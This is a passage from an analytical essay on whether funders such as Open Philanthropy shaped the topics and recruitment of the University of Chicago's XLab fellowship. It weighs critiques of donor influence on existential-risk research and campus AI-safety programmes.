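| 2024 | AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, and "risk multipliers" such as climate-induced migration, vulnerable infrastructure and conflict between states |
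| 2025 | The same list as in 2024 |
| 2026 | AI safety, nuclear security, and the overlap between them |

The 2024 call was especially broad, with suggested topics ranging from DNA screening to seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war. *Call for Applications* (JoNeedsSleep, 2025) and the University of Chicago both repeated the 2024 list of threats for the following summer. *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, drops pathogens and climate and mentions only AI safety, nuclear security and their intersection.

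The timing is consistent with Open Philanthropy having influenced the change, since the 2026 list was the first that XLab published after the award made through the request about transformative AI. Nobody at Open Philanthropy would have had to ask for the change, because a lab hoping for another grant could read the request and shift towards AI on its own. That kind of influence would not show up in a grants database.

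However, XLab leaned towards AI before the 2025 grant. In its 2023 call, it said it expected at least half of the funded projects to be on AI safety and governance. The only grant recorded by then was from 2022, and it didn't single out AI. An even earlier advertisement from CSXR covered only AI and biosecurity, so a short list of topics isn't new either.

XLab also dropped biosecurity and kept its work on nuclear weapons, which is a poor match for the funders' priorities. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was particularly interested in biosecurity and AI, and SFF's donors gave far more to biosecurity than to nuclear risks. If XLab had simply been chasing grants, it would have kept biosecurity and dropped nuclear weapons.

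XLab also gave intellectual reasons for its 2026 subjects. It argued that very few researchers understand both AI and nuclear security, and that nuclear specialists have neglected what happens after a bomb goes off, including nuclear winter and civil defence. These are reasons to study the two chosen subjects, but they don't explain why a student could no longer propose a project on pandemics.

Holz's own views seem to match the 2026 fellowship only in part. He told Physics Today that the risk is generally "AI plus something else", and his first example was AI in nuclear command and control. The fellowship looks a lot like a programme based on that idea. But he also told Shapira that he sees biological threats and climate change as major problems alongside AI and nuclear war. If the fellowship followed his priorities exactly, it would presumably still cover all four.

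It is plausible but unproven that Open Philanthropy's money caused the narrowing, and there are other possible explanations. XLab may have had too few good applicants or mentors in biology and climate, or the staff may have thought that a group of 15 to 20 would learn more from one another if their projects were more alike. More students may also have wanted to work on AI as it improved. No public statement from XLab or its funders appears to explain the change, and it isn't known who paid for the 2026 fellowship.

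The change in who the fellowship is for may matter as much as the change in subjects. In 2023 XLab welcomed students with any amount of previous exposure to existential risk. By 2026 it was looking for people already committed to careers in AI safety or nuclear security, and it expected those with technical projects to have completed ARENA (an AI safety training course) or something similar. These criteria suit a funder trying to build a profession, but they would also suit any programme with more applicants than places.

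Recruitment could bring the fellowship closer to its funders' priorities even without pressure from them. XLab's calls for applications have appeared on effective altruism sites and on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, as well as on the university's own site. Some applicants will therefore already share those priorities. It is hard to say how many without data on where fellows come from.

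### Can the lab disagree with its donors?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), the best-known criticism of this funding model, argues that billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the money for existential risk research and often advise the organisations they fund. Moskovitz, Tuna, Tallinn and Buterin, who all have some connection to XLab's recorded funding, are among the donors it names. The paper predates XLab's first recorded grant and doesn't mention the lab.

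Their deeper complaint is that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. It combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the view that we should maximise total well-being, and the belief that the far future matters most. They think that few people hold this combination of views, and that it appeals to important funders. In their view, a small group shouldn't have so much say over which risks everyone else has to take. They want a wider range of researchers, and they want ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies before governments adopt them. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the paper as a book chapter.

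Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. She added that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified.

Several grantmakers replied that it wasn't. One said that the criticism wouldn't count as "a black mark" against the authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The person running EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, offered to pay for critiques of popular ideas in the movement. A less sympathetic commenter thought the paper tried to cover too much and asserted things it should have argued for. This commenter said that funders may reasonably stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, but admitted that it is hard to tell a wrong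 criticism from an unwelcome one.

The replies are good evidence that these funders didn't intend to punish critics. They are weaker evidence that grantees feel free to speak, because people can censor themselves even when no one would punish them. A small lab with one dominant funder has more reason than most to be careful about what it says.

There is no public sign that XLab has held back, though. Holz also doesn't sound much like the techno-utopians whom Cremer and Kemp describe. When Shapira asked him for the probability of "doom", he defined it as the end of civilisation, perhaps with survivors but without electricity or functioning governments. He didn't mention a lost future in space. He is trying to write an equation for the overall risk, and has found that even mild links between threats can greatly change the answer. He therefore argues for studying them together, since climate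 change, for example, might kill relatively few people directly in the coming decades but make a nuclear war more likely.

Holz defended this position against an interviewer who thought AI was in a category of its own. He also said that he would have no problem with a pause in AI development, and doubted that the leaders of AI companies should decide how much risk is acceptable. These views show that the lab's founder has his own agenda, which gives much more weight to nuclear war and climate change than an AI-first donor probably would. They don't prove that he is independent of his funders, who may well agree with much of what he said.

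### Criticism of campus programmes

A second criticism is about students. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, says that wealthy donors were recruiting students to put rogue AI ahead of other threats. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other critics argue that the movement distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending.

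The article doesn't mention XLab, but its main example is very similar. Open Philanthropy had given more than $1.5 million to two Stanford professors, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, to start an existential risk initiative that supports student research. Like Holz and Evans, they taught a course on human extinction.

Aaron Gertler (2023), who worked for Open Philanthropy, commented under *Washington Post article about EA university groups* on the movement's online forum that less than 5% of the nearly half a billion dollars mentioned in the article had gone to student activities. He also denied that concern about catastrophic AI distracts from present harms, arguing that both come partly from the difficulty of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The 5% figure is a useful correction on scale, but it is weak evidence about influence, because a modest grant can make up most of the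 budget of a student group or a small lab.

Edwards is a better counterexample, because he helped run an initiative that Open Philanthropy funded, yet told a national newspaper that climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI and dismissed one AI takeover scenario as "Not happening". He also complained that online forums were replacing expert review, so that "the academic world is being cut out". XLab partly addresses that complaint by putting the research inside a university and having fellows work with expert mentors.

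Funding can damage a reputation even without proof of interference. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has money from Open Philanthropy, FLI and SFF, pays for reporters to work at major news organisations. Critics attacked it in late 2025. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that supporters of faster AI development accused newsrooms of favouring an ideology by accepting the free labour. The centre replied that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why the funding was needed.

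XLab's funding record includes the same three names, and the lab could face the same accusation, especially if its research affects AI regulation. Its best defence would be work that its donors might not like. The students' attempts to reproduce published AI safety results are a promising example, because some have failed and the donors have spent heavily on AI safety research.
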